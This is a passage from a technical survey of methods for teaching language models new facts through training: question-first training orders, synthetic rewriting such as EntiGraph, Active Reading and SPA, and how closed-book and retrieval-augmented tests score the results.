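|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | 45.9 | 43.2 |
| Grouped | 38.2 | 27.2 |

Scores were higher when questions came before their article, by 11 points in the grouped arrangement and under 3 in the interleaved one. The smaller difference makes sense, because alternating between articles and questions soon puts questions before later articles in either order. The lowest score, 27.2%, was no better than the score from training on the target articles alone. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on questions after the biographies did not change how the model had stored the biographies.

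Adding a stage of practice questions before the mixed stage raised the score from 45.4% to 48.1%, while adding it afterward gave 44.4%. This supports putting questions first, but the gain is small. With roughly 1,260 test questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Lengthening the mixed stage from one epoch to three had a larger effect, raising the score from 33.3% to 45.4%, but ten epochs gave only 46.5%.

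The evidence is therefore stronger for training on questions together with the text that answers them than for any particular order. It is also limited to test scores, as Jiang and colleagues did not probe the trained models to check whether PIT changes how they store facts.

### Other subjects and real users' questions

PIT still helped when the practice documents covered different subjects from the target documents. Jiang and colleagues tested this by using practice articles on subjects such as economics and politics while keeping films as the targets. PIT scored 36.9% on the smaller model and 55.2% on the larger one, compared with 23.6% and 42.8% for the usual order. The smaller model scored about nine points lower than it did after practice on films.

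They then gave the smaller model the same practice on other subjects before training it on the biographies of invented people. It answered 58.1% of the questions correctly, about twice as many as after training on the biographies alone.

The test on real users' questions is weaker evidence because it is small. Jiang and colleagues searched Google with their generated questions and collected 93 similar ones that people had asked. The model trained with PIT answered 27 correctly (29.0%), and the model trained in the usual order answered 20 (21.5%).

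### A second comparison

*Self-Tuning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with Llama-2 7B on short Wikipedia biographies from late 2023, using 1,136 for practice and 127 as targets. Its method, also called Self-Tuning, adds automatically generated tasks to the practice documents, such as writing a title, filling in a missing name, judging whether a statement follows from the text, or writing out the whole document from its topic.

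The method trains the model first on the practice documents, tasks and questions, then on the target documents mixed with the practice questions, and finally on the target documents alone.

| Training | Perplexity on target biographies | Exact answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| Target biographies only | 7.28 | 3.6 |
| Usual order | 6.83 | 5.1 |
| PIT | 2.08 | 11.6 |
| PIT++ | 1.78 | 20.1 |
| Everything mixed | 1.42 | 20.7 |
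| Self-Tuning | 1.11 | 31.5 |

PIT again beat the usual order, but it did much worse than mixing everything. Compared with the usual order, PIT raised the score from 13.9% to 23.1% with Mistral 7B and from 9.4% to 9.5% with Qwen2-7B. When the model practised on biographies and the targets were films, PIT reached only 4.5%, compared with 3.8% for the usual order.

The two sets of results may differ because the models memorised the text to different degrees. Apart from the run on target biographies alone, every method trained on the targets for only three epochs, so several models were still far from memorising them. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, had brought the perplexity of their articles close to 1. In the table, accuracy rises as perplexity falls, so the comparison can't separate the effect of order from that of better memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs,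 Self-Tuning still beat PIT and training on the targets alone, so faster memorisation does not explain all of its advantage.

Self-Tuning scored 23.7% when the model trained on the target documents without the practice questions alongside them. Including those questions seems to help the model store new text in a usable form, and also to reinforce the answer format.

When another model judged whether answers meant the same as the expected ones, the untrained model scored 55.2% with the biography in its prompt, and Self-Tuning scored 37.3%. Self-Tuning appears to have matched the open-book score on exact match, where the untrained model scored 31.8%, but exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

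### Questions written into the text

Other methods attach questions to the passages, so each training example contains both. Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, build these examples without a language model. They use a program that searches the raw text for patterns and turns them into tasks. A title becomes the answer to a request for a summary, and two sentences joined by "therefore" become a question about whether one follows from the other. Each text gets about two tasks. They mix the result with general instructions, which are requests and responses on unrelated subjects.

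They trained LLaMA-7B, Meta's first LLaMA model, on text from three fields. The table shows its average score on standard tests in each field.

| Training data | Biomedicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 58.6 | 34.2 |
| Raw text | 41.7 | 57.6 | 35.0 |
| Reading-comprehension texts | 44.3 | 60.0 | 37.0 |
| General instructions only | 43.3 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading-comprehension texts and general instructions | 47.3 | 63.4 | 38.5 |

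Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on raw text gives the model knowledge but drastically hurts its ability to answer questions. But the loss in the table is modest, and the law score went up. Their stronger evidence that the model gained knowledge is that, after further fine-tuning on the test tasks, it did better than the original in all three fields. Its direct answers had not shown this gain. General instructions alone did better than the reading-comprehension texts alone in finance and law, although they contain no text from either field.

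*Improving Domain Adaptation through Extended-Text Reading Comprehension (2024)* describes a later version in which ChatGPT writes the questions. Because a collection can exceed a billion tokens, a smaller model then learns to write them in the same way.

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) also used a language model to write the tasks. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on existing datasets that pair texts with questions about them, so that it could generate roughly five question-answer pairs for any new text. They then joined several texts and their pairs into longer training examples and computed the loss on every token, including the questions.

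Llama 3 8B trained this way averaged 61.3% on the biomedical tests, compared with 58.4% after ordinary passage training and 53.6% before any further training. In finance it averaged 74.7%, compared with 72.0% and 70.1%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 63.9% and 71.9% without further training. But both training methods also included general instructions, and a model trained on those instructions alone scored 58.6% in biomedicine and 73.3% in finance. About two thirds of the gain over the original model therefore required no text from the field.

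These results provide little evidence about closed-book recall, because many of the tests, such as questions about a medical abstract or the sentiment of a financial headline, supply the relevant text in the prompt. A model can improve on these tests by reading better, without storing any new facts.

Placing a passage before its questions in the same training example may teach few facts. Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, invented 75 news items, such as the definition of a new arithmetic operation, and had Qwen2.5 models write questions and answers about them. The models learned from these pairs when each training example held only a question and its answer. When the news item came earlier in the same example, models of every size tested learned almost nothing from the pairs.

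Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. As with translation and conversion to JSON, the fact is already in the input, so the model has little need to store it. PIT avoids the problem because its questions and articles are separate examples. In the two methods that attach questions to their own passage, the answers mostly train the model to read the passage, so the model has to learn the facts from the passage tokens.

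### Questions that the passage does not answer

In *TELLME*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) follow each training passage with three questions that the passage cannot answer, each with an explanatory answer. The idea comes from research on human learning, which finds that people remember material better after being tested on it. For a passage about a French law against high-frequency trading, GPT-4o mini might write a question about how such trading affects market volatility, so the model being trained has to draw on its general knowledge of the subject. The loss covers the passage and the answers but not the questions. Writing 100,000 examples cost about 12 dollars.

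Kim and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on financial news and compared several arrangements. The scores are averages over the four models on three finance tests.

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| Passage only | 32.7 |
| Questions and answers before the passage | 32.7 |
| PIT, with questions and passages as separate examples | 34.7 |
| Questions and answers after the passage, loss on all tokens | 35.1 |
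| Questions and answers after the passage, no loss on questions | 35.5 |

This seems to reverse the result on the film articles, where placing the questions before their article worked better, but the finance tests cover the field in general, while the film questions cover facts from the target articles. Contextual shadowing is also less of a problem in the finance experiment, because the passage does not contain the answers.

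The gains are small. Across finance and medicine, the models averaged 1.6 points more than before training and 3.3 points more than after training on the same data in the usual order. In medicine alone, they gained only 0.1 points over their scores before training. The training answers also contain knowledge from GPT-4o mini that was not in the passages. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote its own questions and answers, its finance score was 33.6, compared with 33.9 with GPT-4o mini's data and 33.0 before training. The clearest advantage appeared when one of the models was then trained on medical text. Its finance score fell by 0.9% of its earlier value, compared with 5.7% for a model that had been trained on the financial passages alone.

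In *From Amateur to Master*, Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) arrange synthetic material like a school course. A language model writes textbooks for four levels of reader, from high school to researcher, with easy and hard questions on each section. One schedule puts the textbooks first, then the easy questions, then the hard ones. Another also alternates between subjects, section by section. Two small Llama 3.2 models gained about three percentage points on the five subjects where the 3B model lagged furthest behind a larger one, and nearly five in microeconomics. These gains combine the effects of the order and the new textbooks.

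### Training without questions on related documents

PIT needs practice documents with questions, which for the film articles meant roughly 8,500 question-answer pairs. The practice stage also takes time. In the biography experiments, PIT took 6,206 seconds, compared with 1,661 for the usual order and 113 for training on the target biographies alone. An organisation could do the practice stage once and reuse the practised model for many later updates, since it can train on new documents without anyone writing questions about them.

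If the organisation can generate questions about the target documents themselves, the usual order of documents before questions may work well, because the questions then contain the tested facts. *PASTA* (2026) describes a model that answered 2% of questions about recent news correctly before training. It trained on the articles, then on many questions drawn from them, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards it answered 67% correctly, while a model with only the question stage reached 26% after seven rounds. The method of Kou and colleagues also trains on documents before questions about them. Neither study compares this order with the reverse, so neither shows that it is best.

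*IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) presents a method for cases where there are no questions and the developer has not released the base model. A program that analyses grammar splits each document into sentences and turns them into requests with responses. Some requests hide a random word or a whole phrase. In others, the model must list the relations in a sentence as subject, verb and object, or write the sentence from such a list. The loss covers only the response, so an instruction-tuned model continues training in the format it was tuned on.

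Two small models were trained on the test documents and then asked questions about them, and their answers were scored by overlap with the expected wording. The new tasks beat ordinary next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons. They did worse in the other five, all of which used Llama 3.2 3B trained with LoRA. In one run with full training, next-token training reduced that model's score on a set of news articles from 34.7 to 0.2. With the new tasks, it scored between 35.5 and 36.8.

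The gains over the untrained models were much smaller, at most about four points on the news articles and one and a half on scientific papers. The learning rates were $10^{-6}$ or lower, at most a thirtieth of the rate in the film experiments, so the models probably stored few new facts. Each experiment was run only once. The method does more to preserve the models' ability to answer questions than to teach them the documents' contents.

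## Rewriting the documents: repetition against variety

Mixing practice questions with their articles gives a model the same kind of fact in two forms. Developers can add more variety by having a language model rewrite every document many times before training. This turns a small collection into a large one in which each fact appears in many different sentences.

Extra epochs don't have this effect, because they repeat the fact in its original sentence. Suppose the training data give the head librarian's name in $N$ places, and let $c_k$ be the text that comes before the name in place $k$. The average loss on the name is

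$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl[-\ln P_\theta(\text{Ilse Brandt} \mid c_k)\bigr].$$

If the $N$ places are copies of one notice, every $c_k$ is the same, and the model can lower all the terms at once by linking the librarian's name to the cost of the roof. If they are rewrites, the cost comes just before the librarian's name in some versions and long after it in others, so a model that relies on the cost keeps a high loss on many terms. The library's name predicts the librarian's name much more consistently, and it also appears in questions about the librarian. This is probably why varied versions helped so much in the synthetic biographies.

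Repetition also runs out sooner, since another copy of a memorised sentence produces almost no gradient, while a new wording still does.

### Questions as pretraining text

A rewrite can take the form of questions and answers, which makes the two approaches harder to tell apart. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, had a language model rewrite whole articles as texts with lines beginning "Question:" and "Answer:". They named the model trained on these texts "QA SFT", but trained it with the same continued pretraining procedure as their other models, computing the loss on every token.

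Apart from the format, the only difference from ordinary SFT is that the loss includes the questions. The model therefore also practises stating what a question presupposes, for instance that the Orsel Valley Library has a temporary branch. But much of the training goes into predicting questions, which no user will ask it to do. All the pairs about an article also sit in one text, so an earlier pair can reveal a later answer. For anyone who generates their own data, choosing between CPT and SFT largely means choosing what text to generate.

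### How the methods produce variety

Every method prompts a language model, the generator, with a source document and trains on the generator's output. The methods differ in where the variety comes from.

When a generator paraphrases a document, it rewords the text at about the same length, and the versions differ only because its words are sampled at random. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with a mix of four styles taken from earlier work on web text: a version simple enough for a toddler, a clear Wikipedia-style one, a terse and difficult one, and question-answer pairs.

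EntiGraph, the method of Yang, Band and colleagues, varies its texts by combining different items from a document. The generator first lists the people, places and concepts in the document. Given two or three of these in a second prompt, it then describes how they relate in that document. A list of $n$ items gives $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so five items from the library notice would give 10 texts about pairs, and 30 items from a longer document would give 435. One of the 10 texts might connect Ilse Brandt with 14 Mill Street and not mention the roof.

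In Lin and colleagues' Active Reading, the generator proposes its own strategies for studying each document, such as making a timeline of a historical period or an analogy for a difficult concept. It then applies each strategy to the document separately. *EVE* (2026), a framework for building Earth-observation models, uses the same two stages, and its second prompt instructs the generator to return only the resulting document. Active Reading also has a task-specific version, in which the generator first writes questions that might appear on the test and then proposes strategies that would help answer them.

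Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, train the generator itself by reinforcement. Their method, SEAL, repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several candidate lists of its implications.
2. For each list, a copy of the model trains on that list with LoRA.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The list whose copy improves most gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

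The generator then trains on the winning lists alone. If $s_i^{*}$ is the winning list for passage $C_i$, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$-\sum_{i}\ln p_\theta(s_i^{*} \mid C_i),$$

so this step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the passage in the prompt and the list as the target. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), also has the model write the template for its training text, which people had written for SEAL.

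SPA, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, goes back to a fixed set of prompts, seven in all, based on research into how people learn. The prompts ask for an explanation of key concepts, a mind map, a list of implications, critical-thinking questions, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. The generator runs each prompt repeatedly until that prompt has produced a seventh of the training text.

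### Rewriting 117 news articles

Abonizio and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 117 news articles published in 2023 and 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o wrote four questions about each article, 468 in all, and a language model judged the answers by meaning. The training data contained the original articles plus 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 rewritten versions of each, and every run lasted two epochs.

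Training on the articles alone brought only a small gain. With paraphrases or mixed styles, accuracy rose steadily as the number of versions grew. The full mix of four styles did best, scoring a few points below the original model with the right article in its prompt. The three styles without questions did about as well as plain paraphrasing, and question-answer rewrites alone beat those three styles combined. The question generator that Cheng, Gu and colleagues built for their pretraining method barely improved on the original articles, possibly because the articles were too long to use it in the way that had worked best.

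The researchers caution that the question-answer style's lead may be partly due to GPT-4o writing both the test questions and the main set of rewrites. It may have written similar questions for both, although none were identical. Their own check gives this some support. Leaving out the question-answer style lowered accuracy a lot when GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, but less when Llama-2 rewrote the articles itself, and Llama-2's question-answer rewrites alone had no clear advantage. Plain paraphrases worked equally well from either generator.

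The experiment also doesn't separate variety from the amount of training. With batches of 8, two epochs take about 30 updates on the 117 original articles and about 1,200 when 40 extra versions of each are added. Some of the rise in accuracy could therefore come from longer training. A run that repeated the original articles for 1,200 updates would have shown how much.

### Equal amounts of training

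Lin and colleagues made that comparison by training Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps on the Wikipedia articles behind SimpleWikiQA, their set of 3,449 deliberately obscure questions. They did the same with the company filings behind FinanceBench, a set of questions for financial analysts. Each rewriting method supplied about four billion words, and 10% of the training data was general web text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The FinanceBench figures cover only questions that ask for a piece of information.

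| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| None, with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

Variety clearly matters here, because all the methods trained for the same number of steps. Questions have a large advantage over paraphrases on the Wikipedia questions but none on the financial ones. Active Reading matched the open-book score on SimpleWikiQA, but that score is low for an upper limit, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama with the article in its prompt reached 90.6%.

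As the amount of generated text grew, paraphrasing stopped helping early and question-answer pairs somewhat later, while Active Reading was still improving results at four billion words. Better coverage of the articles, which Lin and colleagues first suspected, doesn't seem to explain the difference. When they checked whether the generated texts contained the answers to 100 test questions, question-answer text contained them slightly more often than any other kind. With about 75 generated texts per article, most questions were answerable whichever method had produced the texts, so the gaps that Mecklenburg and colleagues found in small question sets seem to close when the generator writes enough. But Active Reading's texts about the same article shared fewer word sequences with one another than the other methods' texts did. Lin and colleagues think this diversity explains the result, though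 a comparison of four methods can't prove it.

### When paraphrases help, and what works better

Paraphrasing has helped in some studies and hurt in others. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, traced much of the disagreement to batch size. They continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on recent documents, mixed with general text in every batch. In small batches, repeating the original documents helped for about 20 exposures, after which accuracy fell sharply. Adding nine paraphrases to the rotation kept the model improving until about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, the original documents alone worked nearly as well as the paraphrases.

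The likely reason is that a larger batch contains more general text, which also limits overfitting. The biography experiments used batches of 96 and found large gains from rewording, while a study of pretraining with batches of 2,048 found that it hurt. Paraphrases should therefore help most when the collection and the batches are small and there is little general text. But this part of the evidence covers only six documents, and paraphrasing slightly hurt a model with 1 billion parameters.

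Lee and colleagues then compared paraphrases with what they call auxiliary views, which explain the content of a document instead of rewording it. The 36 documents were computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports, all more recent than the models' training data. GPT-5-mini rewrote each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and an exchange on a question-and-answer site. Every training set contained the same number of tokens about the documents, so a set with more views had fewer repetitions of the original.

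GPT-5.4 wrote factual questions from individual sentences in the documents, and inference questions that combine facts. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions that OLMo-2 7B answered correctly after 100 more steps of its original pretraining, with its usual batch size of 1,024.

| Training text | Factual | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original documents | 37.2 | 42.1 |
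| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The views' advantage on inference questions is easy to understand, since a textbook chapter explains connections that a paper leaves to the reader. Their advantage on factual questions is more surprising. The correct answers are phrases from the original documents, and a model trained on views picked them more often even though they appear less often in the views than in the originals or the paraphrases. This lower frequency also makes it less likely that the views leaked the test, although related models wrote both the views and the test.

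The originals remain useful for exact wording. Lee and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gives to the missing words of a factual sentence. By that measure, training on the views alone did worse than training on the original documents alone, and training on a mixture of originals, paraphrases and views did best. The gains in the table are modest, and the best factual score is only 8 points above the untrained model's.

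The benefit of adding views was almost absent at 1 billion parameters, appeared at 7 billion and kept growing up to 32 billion, the largest size tested. Adding views also improved the scores of five other base models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on both kinds of multiple-choice question. When people wrote the views, the benefit still grew with model size, but that test used only two documents.

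Training on paraphrases changed the weights of the feed-forward layers more than training on any other text in the comparison, and adding views reduced the change while raising the scores. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model uses much of its capacity to learn the surface differences between paraphrases, whereas it can fit several explanations of one idea into the same weights. They also added synthetic textbooks on the background knowledge that a document assumes. This helped, but it did not consistently beat paraphrasing when the number of tokens was equal.

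### From 1.3 million to 455 million tokens

EntiGraph is the clearest example of how far this can go. Yang, Band and colleagues took 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand them into 455 million tokens of text about pairs and triples of entities. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two epochs, with about one batch in ten drawn from general web text. They then asked it the 4,609 four-choice questions about the original documents, rewritten to name the article and author so that each question made sense on its own.

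Training on EntiGraph text raised closed-book accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the texts. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of generated tokens. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens left the model slightly worse than before, even after the researchers tuned the number of epochs. Paraphrases improved accuracy so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. The model trained on EntiGraph text also did somewhat better than the original model when both could search the articles.

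It may seem odd that text with no new information can teach a model so much. Yang, Band and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model, in which a language model knows exactly those relations between entities that its training text states. A document may connect A with B and B with C without ever connecting A with C. Each generated text picks two entities and, if a chain of stated relations joins them, states the missing link. A relation that such a text adds with probability $a$ is still missing after $t$ texts with probability $(1-a)^t$. Averaging over all relations gives

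$$\text{accuracy}(t) \approx p + C\Bigl(1 - \sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the documents state, $C$ is the share that the generated texts can fill in, and $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of relations that a text adds with probability $a_k$. Accuracy first grows in proportion to $t$, then logarithmically, and finally levels off because rewriting cannot add a relation that does not follow from the documents.

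The formula fits the measured curve closely, but it has enough free parameters to fit many curves that rise and flatten. It also assumes that stating a relation once is enough, which would make paraphrases useless. Paraphrases help in several experiments, so filling in missing links is probably only part of the explanation.

### Simple prompts at equal length

Tang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the elaborate methods outperform simple ones when all produce the same number of tokens. They used three benchmarks: SQuAD, with 200 Wikipedia passages and 974 questions; QuALITY, with the same 265 texts as EntiGraph; and MultiHop-RAG, with 609 articles and questions that each draw on several articles. The table gives closed-book accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD and MultiHop-RAG, and for Llama 3 8B on QuALITY.

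| Training text | SQuAD, 120 million tokens | QuALITY, 455 million | MultiHop-RAG, 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 | 60.9 |
| Paraphrases | 86.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.6 | 52.3 | not tested |
| SEAL | 74.2 | not tested | not tested |
| EntiGraph | not tested | 56.2 | 85.4 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 | 51.8 | 83.3 |
| SPA | 91.3 | 57.0 | 86.6 |

SPA came first in every comparison, but the plain baselines are more instructive. On SQuAD, a single question-answer prompt came within a point of Active Reading and beat SEAL by 15 points, and simple paraphrases beat SEAL by almost 13. With 974 questions, a score near 90% has a standard error of about one point, so the small differences among the top three methods mean little. The same model scored 91.4% with the passage in its prompt, so a better method would have little room to show an advantage.

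The methods differ more on QuALITY, where the question-answer prompt slightly beat Active Reading and scored about four points below EntiGraph. The comparison somewhat favours EntiGraph, because its score comes from the original experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, while the others used gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper and weaker generator for this task. SPA still scored slightly higher than EntiGraph. On MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B already answered 73.2% of the questions before training and reached 88.4% with SPA, about four points above the other two methods.

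SEAL's poor result is consistent with the original experiment, in which it did well with very little text. Zweiger and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on one SQuAD passage at a time and measured accuracy on that passage's questions. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding the model's own list of the passage's implications gave 39.7%, a list by GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%, and a list by the model after reinforcement learning gave 47.0%. When the model was trained on 200 passages at once, with five lists for each, SEAL reached 43.8% and GPT-4.1's lists reached 39.4%.

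Tang, Wang and colleagues found that SEAL kept its lead only while the generated text was short, and that SPA had overtaken it by 27 generated texts per passage. They attribute this to a collapse in diversity. Reinforcement rewards the kind of list that worked, so the generator writes more and more lists of that kind. They measured repetition by how well the texts compress, with a lower compression ratio meaning more variety. The ratio was 19.2 for SEAL, 9.0 for question-answer pairs, 5.1 for paraphrases, 4.4 for SPA and 4.2 for Active Reading.

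By these ratios, question-answer text was more repetitive than paraphrases, yet it gave higher accuracy on SQuAD, as it did on the Wikipedia questions of Lin and colleagues. Training text that resembles the test can make up for some lack of variety.

Tang, Wang and colleagues also trained on each SPA prompt separately, with 22 million tokens of SQuAD text each time. The scores ranged from 79.0% for key concepts to 85.5% for implications, while all seven prompts together gave 87.7%. Implications and critical-thinking questions alone gave 88.2%, so the other five prompts added nothing on SQuAD. On QuALITY, however, the same two prompts scored 51.5% and the full set scored 52.3%. A mixture of prompts is safer when nobody knows what users will ask.

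### What rewriting costs

The gains require a great deal of generated text. EntiGraph generated 455 million tokens, about 350 for every source token, and training on them took about 41 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. For SQuAD, SPA generated 120 million tokens, about 4,000 for every source token, by rewriting each passage 3,200 times.

Question-answer pairs are expensive to generate, because the generator has to read the whole article each time to write a few short pairs. Yang, Band and colleagues paid over $5,000 for 28 million tokens of them at 2024 prices. At the same rate, 455 million tokens would have cost around $80,000. Prices have since fallen a lot, and gpt-oss-120b costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. SEAL's expense comes from testing its lists. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 lists takes two to three hours if the tests run one after another. SEAL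 also needs questions with known answers about its practice passages.

Larger collections are also harder to learn. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on SimpleWikiQA fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and mixing in much more general text, although the rewritten target articles then made up only 2.5% of the data. It is unclear why general text should help a model recall particular facts.

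They then rewrote all six million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens, about 167,000 per article. Llama 3.1 8B trained for four epochs on this text and an equal amount of general text, and its accuracy on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. That is close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model with 671 billion parameters. It is far below the 66% that an 8-billion-parameter model reached on SimpleWikiQA after studying only the relevant articles. The two question sets differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the larger number of facts the model had to learn.

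Rewriting can also introduce errors. A generator that lists the implications of the library notice might write that the main building will reopen on 19 May 2031, eleven weeks after the closing date, but the notice only says how long the work should take. A model trained on the list would learn the estimate as a fact, and more rewrites of the same kind would reinforce it. SPA's prompts for base models therefore forbid background knowledge and facts the document doesn't mention. Abonizio and colleagues note that a strong generator may already know the events from its own training and add details that the article leaves out.

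Some rewrites don't help even when they are accurate. Tang, Wang and colleagues took five QuALITY documents and trained a separate model on the text from each strategy Active Reading proposed. Many of these models barely improved on the original model, and some did worse. SPA's fixed prompts had a higher average on all five documents.

Whether a better generator improves results depends on the task. Lee and colleagues generated views with eleven different models, and the trained model's factual accuracy stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%, regardless of the generator's size. The amount of text a generator wrote mattered more. Llama 3.1 8B learned slightly more from its own Active Reading text than from text by a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On QuALITY, however, question-answer pairs by GPT-4 Turbo gave 53.0% accuracy, while the same amount by gpt-oss-120b gave 47.5%. SPA also gained three points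 when GPT-4o replaced gpt-oss-120b. The QuALITY texts are long, and many are fiction, so a generator may need more skill to pick out what a reader would ask about than to re-explain a research paper.

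## What closed-book and retrieval-augmented tests measure

Most of the gains described so far come from closed-book tests. Many organisations that train a model on their documents will also give it a search system, and the same training may seem to have achieved very little when the prompt includes retrieved passages. Both results can be right, because closed-book tests depend much more on what the model has stored.

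### What goes into a closed-book score

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions about a set of documents correctly after training. It may have been able to answer some of them before training and guessed a few others. For the rest, it must have stored the fact and recalled it in response to the question's wording. The score also depends on whether the model answers in the format required for grading, which training on question-answer pairs teaches along with the facts.

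Scoring the model before training shows how many questions it can already answer, and this can be subtracted from its later score. Using documents from after the model's cutoff keeps the starting score low, though rarely as low as guessing. For *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues had GPT-4 write four-option questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, which their three models could not have read about. The models still scored 35%, 46% and 48% before any training, compared with 25% for guessing, partly because some answers followed from older knowledge. Open questions are harder to answer without having read the documents. Tang, Ni and colleagues used 600 open questions on news articles from 2025, and three small models answered between 7% and 16% of them without the articles.

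A simple correction for guessing assumes that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random among $L$ options for the others. Its score is then $a = k + (1-k)/L$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 1/L}{1 - 1/L}.$$

With four options, a model would score 48.1% by recalling about 31% of the answers and guessing at random on the rest. The 31% estimate is probably too high, since a model that can rule out even one implausible option guesses better than chance.

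An open-book score gives the other end of the scale, and the share of the gap that training closes is

$$\frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{open}} - a_{\text{before}}}.$$

How well a training method appears to work depends heavily on the ceiling used for comparison. Training on EntiGraph text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the QuALITY questions from 39.5% to 56.2%. A search system raised the untrained model's accuracy to 60.4%, so training achieved 80% of that gain, as Yang, Band and colleagues point out. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt, and training closed only 36% of the gap to that score. The most informative ceiling for a training method is the same model with the right document in its prompt. A trained model could still exceed that ceiling, because training can also improve how a model reads or reasons.

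Reworded questions show whether the model depends on the wording it trained on, and reversed questions show whether it can give a name when prompted with its description. Results on multi-hop questions, which need several facts at once, are harder to interpret. A model can recall each fact and still fail to combine them, so the test should also include a separate question for each fact.

A model can also answer incorrectly because of a flaw in the question, for instance when it doesn't name the article it is about. Missing names in the training text can also lower accuracy. In preliminary experiments for *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) got lower accuracy when they left out details such as the company's name or the story's title.

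Familiarity with the answer format is the hardest part of a test score to separate out. Tang, Ni and colleagues trained one general adapter on 400 examples drawn from all their documents, so it taught the style of answering but little about any one passage. On one set of multi-hop questions, this adapter raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 14.0% to 24.7%, while adapters trained on the relevant passages reached only 18.3%. The same model gained only about two points on a second set, and two other models gained at most three points on either set.

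Han and colleagues found a related effect with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on rewritten versions of the QuALITY stories, then mixed in an equal amount of question-answer pairs about patient records. Accuracy on the stories went up, although the added pairs contained nothing about them. The model apparently learned from the pairs how to recall facts and reason towards an answer. Pairs about the stories helped more, so the model must also have learned facts from those.

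### Marking the answers

The same answer can be right or wrong depending on the marking method. In an example from Tang, Ni and colleagues, a singer broke her nose in an accident, and the expected answer is "her nose". The table shows how three answers score. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the expected answer. It combines precision $P$ (the share of the answer's words that are in the expected answer) and recall $R$ (the share of the expected words that are in the answer) as $2PR/(P+R)$.

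| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Graded by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her nose" | right | 1.00 | right |
| "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" | wrong | 0.33 | right |
| "Tamar Braxton fractured her ankle in an accident" | wrong | 0.22 | wrong |

The long correct answer scores barely better than the wrong one. This affects comparisons with retrieval because a model trained on short answers writes short answers, while an untrained model with a passage in its prompt tends to add explanation. Earlier work that used F1 had found that training adapters on passages worked better than putting the passages in the prompt. When Tang, Ni and colleagues graded answers by meaning, putting the passages in the prompt worked better for two of the three models.

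Another remedy is to check whether the expected answer occurs anywhere in the response, as Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) did in *RE-Adapt*. This accepts long answers but can also accept wrong ones. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gives the example of "Madrid, not Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which passes because it contains "Paris".

Multiple choice avoids both problems. Ovadia and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option, which works even for a base model that cannot follow instructions. But picking the right option is weaker evidence of knowledge than writing out the answer, and it is even weaker if the wrong options are easy to rule out.

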